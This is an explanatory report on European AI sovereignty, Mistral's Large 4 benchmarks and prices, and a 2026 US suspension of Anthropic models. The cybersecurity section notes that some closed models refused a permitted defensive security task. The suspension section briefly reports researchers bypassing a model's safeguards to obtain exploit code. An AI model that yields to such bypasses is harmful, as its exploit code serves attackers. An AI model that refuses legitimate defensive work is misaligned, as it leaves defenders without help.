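# European AI developers and sovereignty: strategy and safety at Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Helsing

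## The companies and the meanings of AI sovereignty

Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Helsing are European companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and sell it as a way to depend less on American and Chinese technology. Mistral, in Paris, trains general-purpose models near the frontier, the highest general capability of any model at a given date. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, stopped competing to build such models in 2024 and now makes specialised language models and software that helps public offices and firms use AI in their work. Helsing, in Munich, builds military software and drones.

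Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Helsing are linked by the idea of AI sovereignty, the ability of a state or organisation to use AI, change it and keep using it without another party's permission. This definition doesn't specify what is to be controlled or against whom, so each use of the term has to. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an essay by four Stanford University researchers, likens defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall, partly because governments and companies use it to mean different things. Governments usually mean agency over the AI that their country relies on, while companies usually mean something more modest, such as running AI on their own premises and being free to drop a supplier.

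### The three companies

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both former Meta researchers (Fortune, 2025). Mistral gives April 2023 as its founding date, while École Polytechnique (2023), where Mensch and Lample studied, gives February. The company sells language models, models that read documents or process speech, a coding assistant and, more recently, computing capacity. Its customers include the French defence ministry, the bank HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral previewed its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, on 6 October 2026 and released an improved version for download on 29 October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks it as the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids*.

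Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 to build large language models in Germany. It has since moved from frontier models to integration software, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 noted in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). It still trains narrower models. At the start of October, dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that the company had released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* lists Deutsche Bank, the software company SAP, the engineering group Bosch and the retail group Schwarz, which owns Lidl, among Aleph Alpha's customers. In September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer.

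Helsing was founded in early 2021 by Gundbert Scherf, who had held a senior post in the German defence ministry, Torsten Reil, who had run the games company NaturalMotion, and the physicist Niklas Köhler. The law firm POELLATH, which advised one of Helsing's investors, describes the original business as using AI to modernise existing fighter jets, submarines and tanks. Its products now include Altra, a software platform for reconnaissance and strikes, and the HX-2, a drone that destroys itself on its target. According to Contrary Research, the company sells only to democracies. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* reported, citing the New York Times, that Ukraine's forces were already using the HX-2. The German parliament's budget committee approved a contract worth €268 million in February 2026, according to UA.News'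 *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*. The drone passed live-fire trials that November, and Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, expected the first deliveries before the end of the year.

### What a model consists of

Much of what follows depends on the fact that a trained AI model is a file. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. During training, a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts a huge set of numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. These numbers are the model's *weights*, also called parameters. When training ends, the weights are kept in the file, and anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who can run it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program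 use another over the internet.

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill a little over a terabyte, the size of the official file that Spider's Web described in *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Volunteers have compressed the model to 298 gigabytes by storing each weight in little more than two bits, which reduces precision. Only some 52 billion weights are used to process any one fragment of text. This reduces calculation but saves hardly any memory, because the subset changes from one fragment to the next and all the weights must remain available. A single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a version of Large 4 at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. A gaming computer with 16 to 32 gigabytes practically cannot. Anyone can therefore obtain the file, and organisations that can pay for the hardware can put it to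 use.

Making the file costs far more than copying it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a round assumption rather than Mistral's figure, together they would perform 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 FLOP after about 30 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk.

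A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. A model near the frontier can still be well behind the best one. In blind comparisons of code that Mistral published with the weights of Large 4, graders preferred the answer of Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, on 78% of prompts.

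An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Full open source requires more. Dutchcowboys points out that the release of Large 4 does not include the original training data or a full account of how Mistral made the model. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* explains that the licence lets users modify the model and build commercial products on it, but that a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to the model as a service. A model can be frontier, open-weight, both or neither.

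### Five things that sovereignty can mean

Public argument about sovereignty often starts with where data is stored and which countries' laws apply to it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. An American court could therefore order the release of medical files stored in Frankfurt if an American company runs the server. Concern about laws of this kind lay behind the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a scheme for rating cloud services, according to InfoQ's *EU's Cloud Sovereignty SEAL Ranking Forces Governance and Resilience Trade-offs* (2025). Using a European provider does not completely settle the matter either. In August 2026 Mistral began to let customers choose whether their requests run in Europe or in the United States, but some limited transfers to subcontractors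 may still leave the chosen region, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*.

Sovereignty also depends on who operates the model, because the operator can raise the price, replace the model or switch it off, and may have to do so if a government orders it. In June 2026, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and demand for European alternatives rose. A customer that runs the model on its own machines decides for itself whether to switch it off. Mistral says most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments.

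Sovereignty also concerns who can inspect, change and keep the model itself. Open weights help most with keeping it, since the developer cannot delete a copy held by someone else. They also let an organisation train the model further on its own documents. They help less with inspection, because although anyone can read the weights, nobody can yet work out from them everything the model will do, and the training data that might explain its behaviour is usually unavailable.

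Ownership means the right to decide what the company does next, including which models it trains, whether it keeps publishing them and to whom it sells itself. Governments care about this right even when very little money is involved. At the end of November 2026, Germany's digital ministry confirmed a plan to take a stake in Cohere for one euro. dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* reports that the stake carries extensive special rights and that the company commits to securing jobs, research and investment in Germany. These terms benefit the German state but give a town hall that uses the software no new power over it. Calling Helsing a German company also doesn't fully describe who owns it. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led its €450 million financing round in 2024, although leading a round does not amount to control.

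All of this depends on the supply of chips and cloud services on which the model runs. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 of advanced chips, which mostly American companies make. *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) reported that he thought it too early for Mistral to design its own. Chips and cloud services create different kinds of dependence. A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, while a chip already on the customer's premises keeps working after an export ban, though the customer will have trouble replacing it.

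A service often meets some of the five senses of sovereignty but not others. Mistral sells its models through the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon while publicly arguing for moving European AI off American infrastructure, a contradiction that Raconteur attributes to the economics of a young company. A bank that uses Mistral through Microsoft has a French developer but an American operator, and its data can fall under American law. Whether that arrangement is sovereign depends on which sense is meant. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with 48 criteria in eight categories and a separate scale on which "data sovereignty" is level 2, "technological autonomy" level 3 and "full sovereignty" level 4.

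None of the five requires self-sufficiency, which would mean making every component at home. The Stanford essay calls self-sufficiency costly and, for most countries, unfeasible. It favours the capacity to choose one's dependencies and change them when needed, but warns that this can create a false sense of security because suppliers keep their leverage. The Tony Blair Institute likewise advises leaders against trying to own every model and data centre. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christian Müller, who heads the Schwarz Group's IT division, defines digital sovereignty as strategic freedom of choice, systems that work together, and holding the keys to one's own data. His division sells cloud services, and his definition leaves out chips, which the division has to buy.

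### A hospital in Frankfurt

Doctors at a hypothetical hospital in Frankfurt use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to summarise patient records. The hospital has downloaded the model and runs it on its own servers, which contain American chips. How sovereign the hospital is depends on the definition used.

The hospital does well on data because its records stay in the building, under German and EU law. Z.ai is subject to Chinese law but never receives the records, so it would have none to hand over if Beijing ordered it to. An American order would also yield no records, as long as the hospital has not given an American contractor remote access or connected the model to software that sends text elsewhere. The hospital also does well on operation, since its own staff start, stop and update the system. That work takes skill, and Simon Koolstra of the consultancy Rewire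 told Dutchcowboys that even large clients often lack the people to check quality after a change of model.

The hospital mostly controls the model. It can adapt its copy and keep it for as long as it likes, whatever Z.ai or the Chinese government later decides. But it cannot see the training data and has no claim on the next version. If Z.ai stops publishing weights, the hospital's model will still work but will gradually become outdated.

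The hospital is not sovereign in the sense of ownership, because nobody in Frankfurt, Berlin or Brussels has a say in what Z.ai does. In the sense of supply, it depends on foreign chips but not on foreign cloud services, because it rents none. US export restrictions could not turn off the machines already installed, but they could make them hard to replace or expand.

The hospital is well protected against a Chinese developer that wants to withdraw its product, but not against an American government that wants to limit the sale of chips. Replacing GLM-5.2 with Large 4 would not change this. It would replace a Chinese company with a European one, which would improve the answer on ownership and leave the other four nearly unchanged. Since August 2026 Mistral has also offered GLM-5.2 on its own platform, under the same regional controls as its own models. A hospital that took up this offer would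 still use a Chinese model, but a French company would operate it, and the hospital would no longer need its own servers or staff to run them.

### Control and safety

The hospital could score well on all five counts and still break data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This law governs why an organisation uses personal information, how long it keeps it and how it secures it. A hospital that lets every employee read the doctors' queries has a data protection problem even if its server is fully sovereign. Similarly, menow.fr argues that running Large 4 locally does not secure it, because somebody still has to set permissions for AI agents, decide how long to keep data and manage the servers.

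Safety concerns whether a system causes serious harm, through its own errors or through misuse. None of the five senses of sovereignty measures this, so a hospital can have complete control over a model that gets dosages wrong.

Giving customers their own copy of a model can improve safety in some ways and weaken it in others. A hospital with its own copy can test and approve one fixed version, knowing that no supplier will change it overnight. Outside researchers can examine the same weights. But the developer loses some control. According to iXBT, Mistral warns that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over when somebody runs the weights on their own machines, so the new operator has to supply its own. If Mistral later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can correct its own service that day, but it cannot recall the copies. Mistral does not release every model openly; only selected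 partners under contract may use its version of Large 4 for advanced cybersecurity work.

The same difficulty is more serious with weapons. An army that can rewrite its drones' software without asking the manufacturer could repair a fault in the field, but it could also remove the step at which a human operator approves a strike. In both cases, the control that protects users from a supplier also lets them remove the supplier's restrictions, and a thief or careless administrator who gets hold of the system can do the same. When does seeking control over AI also make it safer, and when does it conflict with safety?

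## How far European models are from the frontier

An organisation with its own copy of a model is limited to what that model can do, so the further the model is behind the best ones available elsewhere, the more capability the organisation gives up for independence. Of the three companies, this comparison applies only to Mistral, since Aleph Alpha has stopped competing on general capability and Helsing never did. At the beginning of December 2026, Mistral's best model, Large 4, was far behind the leading American models and clearly behind several Chinese models that anyone can download. It did much better in coding.

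### General capability

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts the tests into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. In the main knowledge-work test, a model must produce finished documents for a simulated business project with thousands of files. In the coding tests, it changes open-source software and carries out tasks by typing commands. The science tests cover physics problems and laboratory-style computing, and the general tests cover hard academic questions and factual recall, with credit for not inventing answers.

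A model with 52 points on the index is better than a model with 26, but not twice as good, because the score isn't a percentage of correct answers. In the business test, for example, Artificial Analysis compares submissions in pairs, turns the outcomes into an Elo rating like those used in chess, and rescales the rating to fit the index.

Press reports in late October gave Large 4 a score of 26 on version 5 of the index, and Artificial Analysis still listed that score on 2 December. The table below compares it with the scores of other open-weight models, which Artificial Analysis listed on 22 November, and of three closed models, which come from a comparison that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 models. Google has an interest in its own models ranking well, but Artificial Analysis had itself named Gemini 4 Carbon the new leader on 28 October.

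| Model | Developer | Weights | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | open | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 32 |
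| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | open | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | open | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI, China | open | 30 |
| **Mistral Large 4** | **Mistral, France** | **open** | **26** |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI, US | open | 18 |

Large 4 is 33 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon and 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also comes from an open-weight developer. The decision to publish weights therefore can't explain most of Mistral's distance from the frontier. This comparison predates November, when Artificial Analysis reported a small gain for Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, and second place for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models.

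The eighth place in the press reports matches the November list, but that list is a selection of twelve models and leaves out some strong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks large open models on a different scale, and all twelve of its entries on 20 November were Chinese, so Mistral's Large 4 was not among them. If that list is complete down to its last entry, eighth place overstates Mistral's standing.

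When Mistral launched the preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it claimed that the model significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. By 22 November this no longer held for the United States, because Inkling 2 Small was five points ahead. Mistral still leads the models on the list from outside the United States and China. The nearest is K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, with a score of 18.

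The index may put Mistral at a disadvantage because its tests are mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. A Portuguese ministry might find the model more useful than its score suggests, though it would have to test the model against Chinese ones, whose developers also train on many languages.

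### Scores from different versions

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, so older scores cannot be compared directly with current ones. On the current version, Mistral's flagship, Large 4, scores 26 and the much smaller Mistral Small 4 scores 4. Small 4 had scored 27 in April 2026, before the change, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026).

Once every leading model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can't separate them, so Artificial Analysis replaces it with a harder one and all the scores drop. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a…* reported that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 with the move to version 4.0 of the benchmark. In June 2026, for version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and changed how much the tests count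 towards the overall score. Version 5 followed on 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights of Large 4.

Gaps between models' scores are no safer to compare across test versions than the scores themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, listed the best open models at 54 points and the best closed model at 60, a gap of 6 points. The gap is now 13. Open models may have lost ground since then, but the harder tests could also have spread the same difference in ability over more points.

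Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which is the scale behind the ranking of large open models above. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time, so two models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 341 and the twelfth model in that ranking scored 318.

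### Coding and cybersecurity

Artificial Analysis also publishes two specialised indices. The Coding Agent Index tests whether a model can do software work from start to finish, including changing existing programs, working in a terminal and answering questions about a large codebase. The Cyber Index tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software, reproduce them and fix them.

When Mistral released the weights for Large 4, it published a score of 48% on the Coding Agent Index. That matched GLM-5.3, the best open model in Mistral's comparison, and Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task. Mistral also published the results below. They come from outside testers, Artificial Analysis and the American company Cognition, but Mistral chose which tests and rivals to show.

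| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3% | 34% |

FrontierCode tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its leads on both benchmarks are tiny. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, which Artificial Analysis runs three times each, so one percentage point is about two attempts out of 198. Artificial Analysis's edition of FrontierCode has 132 tasks, so 0.4 points would be about half a task. The coding results include Kimi K3 but not its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro. In late October, Large 4 seems to have been about as good at coding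 as the best open models Mistral compared it with, while using fewer tokens than GLM-5.3.

Mistral had a clearer win in blind comparisons of code, which it ran with the data company Surge AI. Graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Large 4 easily, as the previous section noted.

In the three weeks between preview and release, Large 4's Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral attributed the earlier figure to private testing by Artificial Analysis when it launched the preview, but later labelled it self-reported. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, so the 13-point gain adds about 1.3 points to the total, which rose by one point, from 25 to 26. The extra training made Large 4 better at the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests but barely changed its general standing. It also made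 the model cheaper to use, and Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of an index task fell from $4.21 to $2.06.

The preview and the finished model can't be compared directly on the coding index, because one of the index's tests changed. Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview, and the finished model scored 48%. The preview's score is the average of three tests, including DeepSWE, which FrontierCode had replaced by early November.

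Cybersecurity is harder to judge. Mistral says in its release summary that Large 4 leads open-weight models on defensive security benchmarks, but its own chart of the Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Comparison with closed models is complicated by refusals. On one of the index's three tests, the preview of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero. Mistral explains that those two models refused the task, and presents Large 4's willingness to do it as an advantage for people who defend software.

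A company that needs to prove a flaw before repairing it gets no help from a model that refuses, so a model's willingness to do this work may well be an advantage. But the test then measures what a developer permits as well as what its model can do, and a near-zero score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. Large 4's rank on the Cyber Index is good evidence that it is useful for defence, but weak evidence that Mistral has caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

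### Money, chips and model size

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, which AFP called the biggest technology fundraising in European history. The round valued the company at over €21 billion, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. AFP also reported that OpenAI was valued far above Mistral and that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

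At $1.15 to the euro, Mistral's €21 billion valuation is about $24 billion, and Anthropic would be worth about 83 times as much. At parity the ratio would be 95, so the exchange rate hardly matters. Mistral's record round was about $3.5 billion, which Anthropic could raise at its reported valuation by selling less than 0.2% of its shares. Mistral's valuation comes from a completed round and Anthropic's from a reported plan, so investors could still pay less for Anthropic, but even at half the price the ratio would be above 40.

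Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips for about two months, or some 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $22 million, less than 1% of the September round. This estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and the machines that serve customers, where a richer company has the advantage. It can try many more ideas before committing to a final run and start the next run sooner.

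Mensch describes Europe's difficulty as a balance-sheet problem, meaning that it has the talent but lacks the capital and computing power. The Romanian outlet DC News, relaying a Politico interview, reported the remark from a digital summit in Berlin in autumn 2026. This is a plausible explanation for Europe's gap with American companies, but it explains less of the gap with Chinese ones.

Model size provides a rough check on Mensch's account. The computation needed to train a model on a given amount of text grows with its active weights, the ones it uses for each fragment of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active weights and Mistral's Large 4 has 52 billion, so Moonshot would have needed about twice as much computation for the same text, which fits Mensch's account. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has only 16 billion active weights and scores seven points higher than Large 4. Xiaomi's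 MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about as many total weights as Large 4 but fewer active ones, and it scores four points higher.

Model size therefore does not explain why Mistral trails DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Those two may have trained on more or better text, or spent longer on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. Some of this also costs money. Mensch says that reinforcement learning on Large 4 shows no sign of reaching its limit, and the model's jump on Terminal-Bench supports him for coding. But Large 4 gained only one point on the whole index in the same weeks, which is a reason not to expect reinforcement learning to close the general gap quickly.

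### Ecosia and the price of sovereignty

Customers' choices are better evidence of a model's quality than benchmarks, because customers use models for their own tasks and pay for them. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because it concluded that they did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said that switching to Chinese models had halved costs and improved overall performance, according to DC News.

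When asked whether companies should accept a worse price or worse performance for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch said there was no trade-off between competitiveness, quality and sovereignty. If Ecosia's account is right, it did face such a trade-off, and it left its European supplier because it found the supplier worse and more expensive.

Ecosia is only one customer, and an unusually price-sensitive one. A search engine may have to run a model on many queries that each earn very little, whereas a bank might use one for a few thousand expensive decisions. The report also doesn't name the models Ecosia switched from and to, so the Mistral model it dropped may have been older and weaker than Large 4.

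Current prices suggest that the problem remains. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price per million tokens, assuming a typical mix of input and output text. This price is $0.40 for Large 4 and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also has the higher intelligence score. A customer with no particular interest in coding or in using a European model would save more than half by choosing DeepSeek, about the same saving that Ecosia reported.

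Mensch's claim is stronger for coding. GLM-5.3 costs $0.90 on the same measure, compared with $0.40 for Large 4, which matches it on the Coding Agent Index with 47% fewer tokens. If the mixture of tokens is similar, a coding task on Large 4 costs about 24% as much as on GLM-5.3 (0.53 × 0.40 / 0.90). A software company choosing between those two would give up nothing by buying European. Whether buyers give something up for sovereignty depends on the task and the rival model, so Mensch's general claim is better read as a commercial aim.

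Chinese rivals also weaken an advantage Mistral has over closed American services, which is that customers can keep a copy of the model and run it themselves. DeepSeek and Z.ai offer this too. For a customer like the Frankfurt hospital, which already runs a Chinese model on its own servers, Mistral's remaining selling points are a European developer, European support and a say over future versions. Some governments will pay for those, but Ecosia evidently would not.

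### Where the word "frontier" fits

The term "frontier developer" doesn't fit Mistral as a maker of general-purpose models in December 2026. Its 33-point gap on the Intelligence Index is too wide to count as "near the highest general capability", even allowing for the test being in English, and six Chinese developers and one American developer have released stronger open models. The term fits Mistral better in narrower fields, since its models are at or close to the best open-weight models for coding and among the stronger open models for defensive cybersecurity.

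People often cite two other European-founded companies as evidence that Europe can lead in AI. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators. Its founders are researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion, an early open image model. ElevenLabs makes software that turns text into speech. Two Poles founded it in 2022, and its main offices are in London and New York. The Intelligence Index doesn't measure image or speech generation, so Mistral's score isn't evidence about either company's work.

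Neither company makes a frontier model in the sense used here, which requires general capability. A system that produces the best images or speech still can't repair software or analyse a contract. Each company could still be a frontier developer in its own field if people preferred its images or voices in blind comparisons with the best American and Chinese ones at the time. That is easier than matching Claude or Gemini, partly because the models can be much smaller. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 image model, released in 2024, has 12 billion weights, and Mistral's Large 4 has nearly 90 times as many. A European lead in images or speech would show that European researchers can compete where the cost of entry is low. A ministry that wants a model to write its software or plan its logistics would still have to choose between Mistral and a stronger foreign model.

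## The dispute over whether Europe needs its own frontier models

In autumn 2026, European politicians and companies argued openly about whether to spend heavily on a European model near the frontier. A ministry that finds Mistral's models too weak can already buy an American model or download a Chinese one. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could profit from AI without leading the field. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called this view "a fundamental error" in October, and the leaders of the 27 EU countries discussed the question in Dublin in November.

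### The case for building on foreign models

In her yearly State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen said Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. A year earlier, she had said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" (Science|Business, *Europe's independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*). She now compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented but people all over Western Europe mastered. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission says Europe has the data to do the same with AI in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

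The economic case for this is fairly strong. Suppose a Swedish company sells contract-drafting software that runs on Claude. It pays Anthropic for each request and keeps the rest of what its customers pay. The company can switch if a rival's model becomes better or cheaper. In late October the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of one another on the Intelligence Index, so a buyer has real alternatives and avoids the continual spending a developer needs to stay at the frontier.

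Europe also has a lot to gain from using existing models. Von der Leyen said 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Bringing the rest of the EU up to Finland's level wouldn't require a European frontier model.

In the same speech, von der Leyen argued on safety grounds that developers should slow down work on models that help build their successors, though she didn't connect this to whether Europe needs its own frontier models. She said she would invite the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support a slowdown. A new European lab racing to catch up would make a slowdown harder to agree on, but a government without a leading lab has little to offer in such talks. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026)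 points out that her response to the AI-assisted hacking she warned about was partnerships and a meeting.

She didn't reject European models altogether. In the same speech she said Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and more computing power, but she gave no figures for either. Her disagreement with Mensch is therefore mostly about how good European models have to be, and for which uses.

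### Mensch's reply

ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* quotes at length from a column Mensch wrote for Le Monde. In it he argues against "serious people" who want the United States and China to pay for the models while Europe supplies applications, industrial data and professional expertise. They cite the internet, where the value went to those who built services on it. Mensch answers that nobody owned the internet's open protocols, whereas a closed model has an owner who can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access. He adds that the model determines what an application built on it can do. He predicts that if Europe accepts this arrangement, it will get "second tier export versions" of AI and pay trillions of euros to license them.

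The contract-drafting company has an obvious answer, which is to change models when one owner behaves badly. This works against a greedy supplier. It works less well against a government, because the three leading closed models all come from the United States and one order from Washington could cover them all. Mensch doesn't object to applications as such, and told Politico that manufacturing was Mistral's largest market. But he called building them without controlling the models "a complete trap", DC News reported. He also sells the alternative, so his argument needs checking step by step. It consists of four claims:

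1. European industry, science and defence will come to depend on frontier models.
2. The foreign companies that own these models, or their governments, may withdraw them, restrict them or raise their price.
3. Downloadable foreign models don't remove the dependence, because nobody in Europe can count on the next release.
4. Europe can build good enough models of its own at a bearable cost.

The case for European frontier models depends on all four premises. If Europe could do most of its work with last year's models, for example, losing access to this year's would be a nuisance rather than a threat.

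### Which work depends on the frontier

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of dependence, because defenders need tools as good as their attackers'. Von der Leyen warned that models now in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. If she is right, a power company that checks its software with a weaker model than its attackers use will miss some of the vulnerabilities they find.

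Most other work is less demanding. A system that finds cracks in turbine blades works just as well after a stronger model appears elsewhere. The manufacturer may fall behind if a foreign competitor uses the stronger model to design better turbines, but that takes years and depends on much besides AI. Research is somewhere in between, since a laboratory with a weaker model may still make a discovery, but only after a rival has made it. Even in defence the need varies. Helsing sells drones without making a general-purpose frontier model, while a military cyber unit might want the best one available.

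The frontier may become more important for ordinary businesses too. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, argues that the gap in economic value between the output of frontier models and that of merely good ones has widened substantially over the past year. That would strengthen Mensch's first claim, but ICLE uses it to argue against restricting foreign AI in Europe. As the gap widens, European customers lose more by settling for a domestic model that is far behind the best. Growing dependence on the frontier is therefore a reason to build European models only if Europe can get close to it.

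### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence that foreign models can become unavailable comes from June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

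At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, S&P Global (2026) reported. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm.

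The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but if its test was sound, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little.

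On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

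These events show that the US government can take an American model away from every European customer within hours, by private letter. The government gave Anthropic no details of its security concern in the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Restricting foreigners' access to AI itself was new, since American controls had for years covered the chips and tools behind it, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

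Washington also seems prepared to do it again. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. For a few days, some American organisations had access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting for it. That delay, though very brief, is the closest the record comes to the second-tier access that Mensch predicts.

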